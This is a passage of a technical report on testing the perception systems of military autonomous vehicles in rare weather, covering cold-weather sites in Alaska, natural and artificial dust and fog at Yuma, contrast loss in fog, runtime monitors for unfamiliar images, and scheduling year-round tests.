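Half a century ago, when Fort Greely was too warm, the Alaskan center sent people and equipment up the valley to Northway. About 20 percent of winter days there reached −40 °F, compared with about 11 percent at the station next to Fort Greely. The center could also find colder air nearby at Bolio Lake, inside the test area, which was often 10 to 15 degrees colder than the main weather station because cold air drains into low ground.

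Forecasting is much better now than it was then, and Gibson reports that the center's meteorologist has also learned the microclimates around the post. A small team with a drone, a few cameras and a rented truck could wait at home and leave when the forecast looked right. An 80,000-pound armored carrier can't travel at a day's notice, so the team would need suitable target vehicles already parked at several sites.

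Sending a team when bad weather is forecast is probably the best remedy for brief conditions. It is less reliable for ice fog, which may clear before the team arrives, and the team will miss anything that forecasters fail to predict. Teams that chase bad weather will also record far more of it than a unit would normally meet, so an average score over their recordings would not represent performance over a real winter.

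### Dust and fog made to order

Natural dust storms are a harder problem because no nearby American desert has them reliably. In their comparison of Yuma and Fort Irwin, described earlier, Harmon and colleagues found that dust storms are infrequent at both sites and that prolonged ones don't occur in any of the southwestern deserts. They accept dust raised by vehicles as a partial substitute.

Dust raised by vehicles is a better substitute for a dust storm when testing an engine than when testing a camera. An air filter clogs in much the same way whether wheels or wind raised the dust, but the two look different in an image. A truck's plume trails behind it, with clear sky above, and is gone in a few minutes, while a storm dims the sun and covers the whole scene for hours. A detector trained on plumes might learn to associate dust with vehicles, which would raise its score at Fort Irwin and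 produce false alarms in a storm. Testers could check for this by having a truck raise dust just outside the camera's view and counting the detections while no vehicle is in view.

Yuma can also produce rain and blowing dust artificially. *Rain and dust on demand at U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground* (Schauer, 2016) describes a rain facility with more than 500 nozzles and a fan that can drive the water at up to 50 miles an hour. A separate steel chamber blows silica powder at equipment for six hours at a time, and crews often take the item straight to the range afterward. That sequence would suit a camera because a scratched or dusty window spoils images long after a storm has passed, but the chamber test doesn't reproduce the view through a mile of dusty air.

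The geometry explains why. In fog or dust, the share of a target's contrast that survives over a distance $R$ is about

$$C = e^{-3.9\,R/V}$$

where $V$ is the visibility, the distance at which only 2 percent is left. In natural fog with a visibility of 200 meters, a truck 100 meters away keeps 14 percent of its contrast. To get the same loss across a 10-meter chamber, the staff would need fog ten times as thick. But the truck would then be ten times as large in the image, so a detector might find it easily and still fail outdoors. A scale model would correct the size, though not the light from the sky that real fog scatters into the camera.

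A thermal camera that works in a smoke screen may fail in a natural fog that looks no thicker to a soldier, so smoke that matches a fog's visibility isn't enough to test one. Many smokes consist of particles less than a micrometer across, which scatter visible light strongly but let through much of the infrared at wavelengths around ten micrometers. Natural fog droplets are often ten micrometers or more across and block both.

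Before relying on artificial fog, a center should park one vehicle at fixed distances and record it with every sensor in both natural and artificial fog, at several matched visibilities. If a detector's recall and false alarms agree between the two, the center can use artificial fog to test that detector. The center has to wait for natural fog only once, for this comparison, and can then make as much artificial fog as it needs.

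Sands and colleagues advise test crews to keep idling vehicles and generators away from the test area, because exhaust moisture readily forms ice fog between −25 °F and −45 °F. A crew that wants to test a camera in ice fog could park idling trucks upwind of the target, which would produce real ice crystals in natural winter light. The crew would still need suitable cold, which Fort Greely, Alaska, gets for about 240 hours in an average year.

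Simulation can supply examples of rare combinations of conditions once engineers have checked it against field images. It may be the only way to produce enough examples of floods, large fires and battlefields, but these conditions also have the fewest field images to check it against.

### Using the system before the gaps are filled

An army can also forbid a vehicle to drive itself in conditions that nobody has tested. This costs nothing to develop, but it keeps the vehicle off the road. A −40° limit would have stopped a vehicle in Fairbanks on at least 29 days in the winter of 2025–26. Many of those days were close together, which makes the loss worse, because a unit can manage without its robot trucks more easily on scattered days than for two weeks in January.

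A limit on use works only if the crew knows when it applies. The runtime monitors described earlier can easily warn the crew of poor visibility. To catch conditions that nobody thought to list, a monitor has to compare each new image with the training images and warn the crew when the new image is very different from all of them.

False alarms are the main weakness of such monitors. Suppose 1 percent of images are unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. Out of 10,000 images, it raises 90 correct warnings and 495 false ones, so only about 15 percent of its warnings are right. A crew would soon stop paying attention to them. Requiring the monitor to flag images steadily for several seconds before it warns the crew would remove many of the false warnings, since fog lasts longer than a passing glare.

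Developers can test a monitor by withholding a familiar condition from training, so they don't have to wait for a strange one to occur. For example, they can train both the detector and the monitor on data without snow, then run them on snow. The useful measure is how many of the detector's mistakes the monitor fails to flag. A monitor that flags snow may still miss smoke, so they should repeat the test with every condition in their data.

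### A year of seasons against a deadline

Testing a system in every season takes a year, and few programs will wait that long. A team that updates its model every 90 days, as the XVIII Airborne Corps did, will replace it four times in that time, so no version would complete a full year of live tests. Fast retraining could shorten the update cycle to days.

The recordings can be ready before the software is. Footage recorded this winter by a camera on a mast at Fort Greely can be used to test a model trained in 2029, provided the footage has been kept out of the training data. A program could start recording when it signs the contract, since designing and building the vehicle will usually take more than a year.

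The staged release described earlier would let a system enter service before its recordings are complete. A vehicle delivered in April, for example, might not be allowed to drive itself in snow until after its first winter. An army at war might reasonably lift that limit early. Its commanders would then know they were taking a risk with snow, and could send a few vehicles out first.

Old recordings become less useful when the hardware changes, because a new thermal camera may produce sharper images or use a different infrared band. A crew that wants its footage to stay useful should record with more than one camera, at the highest resolution it can store, and keep the raw data.
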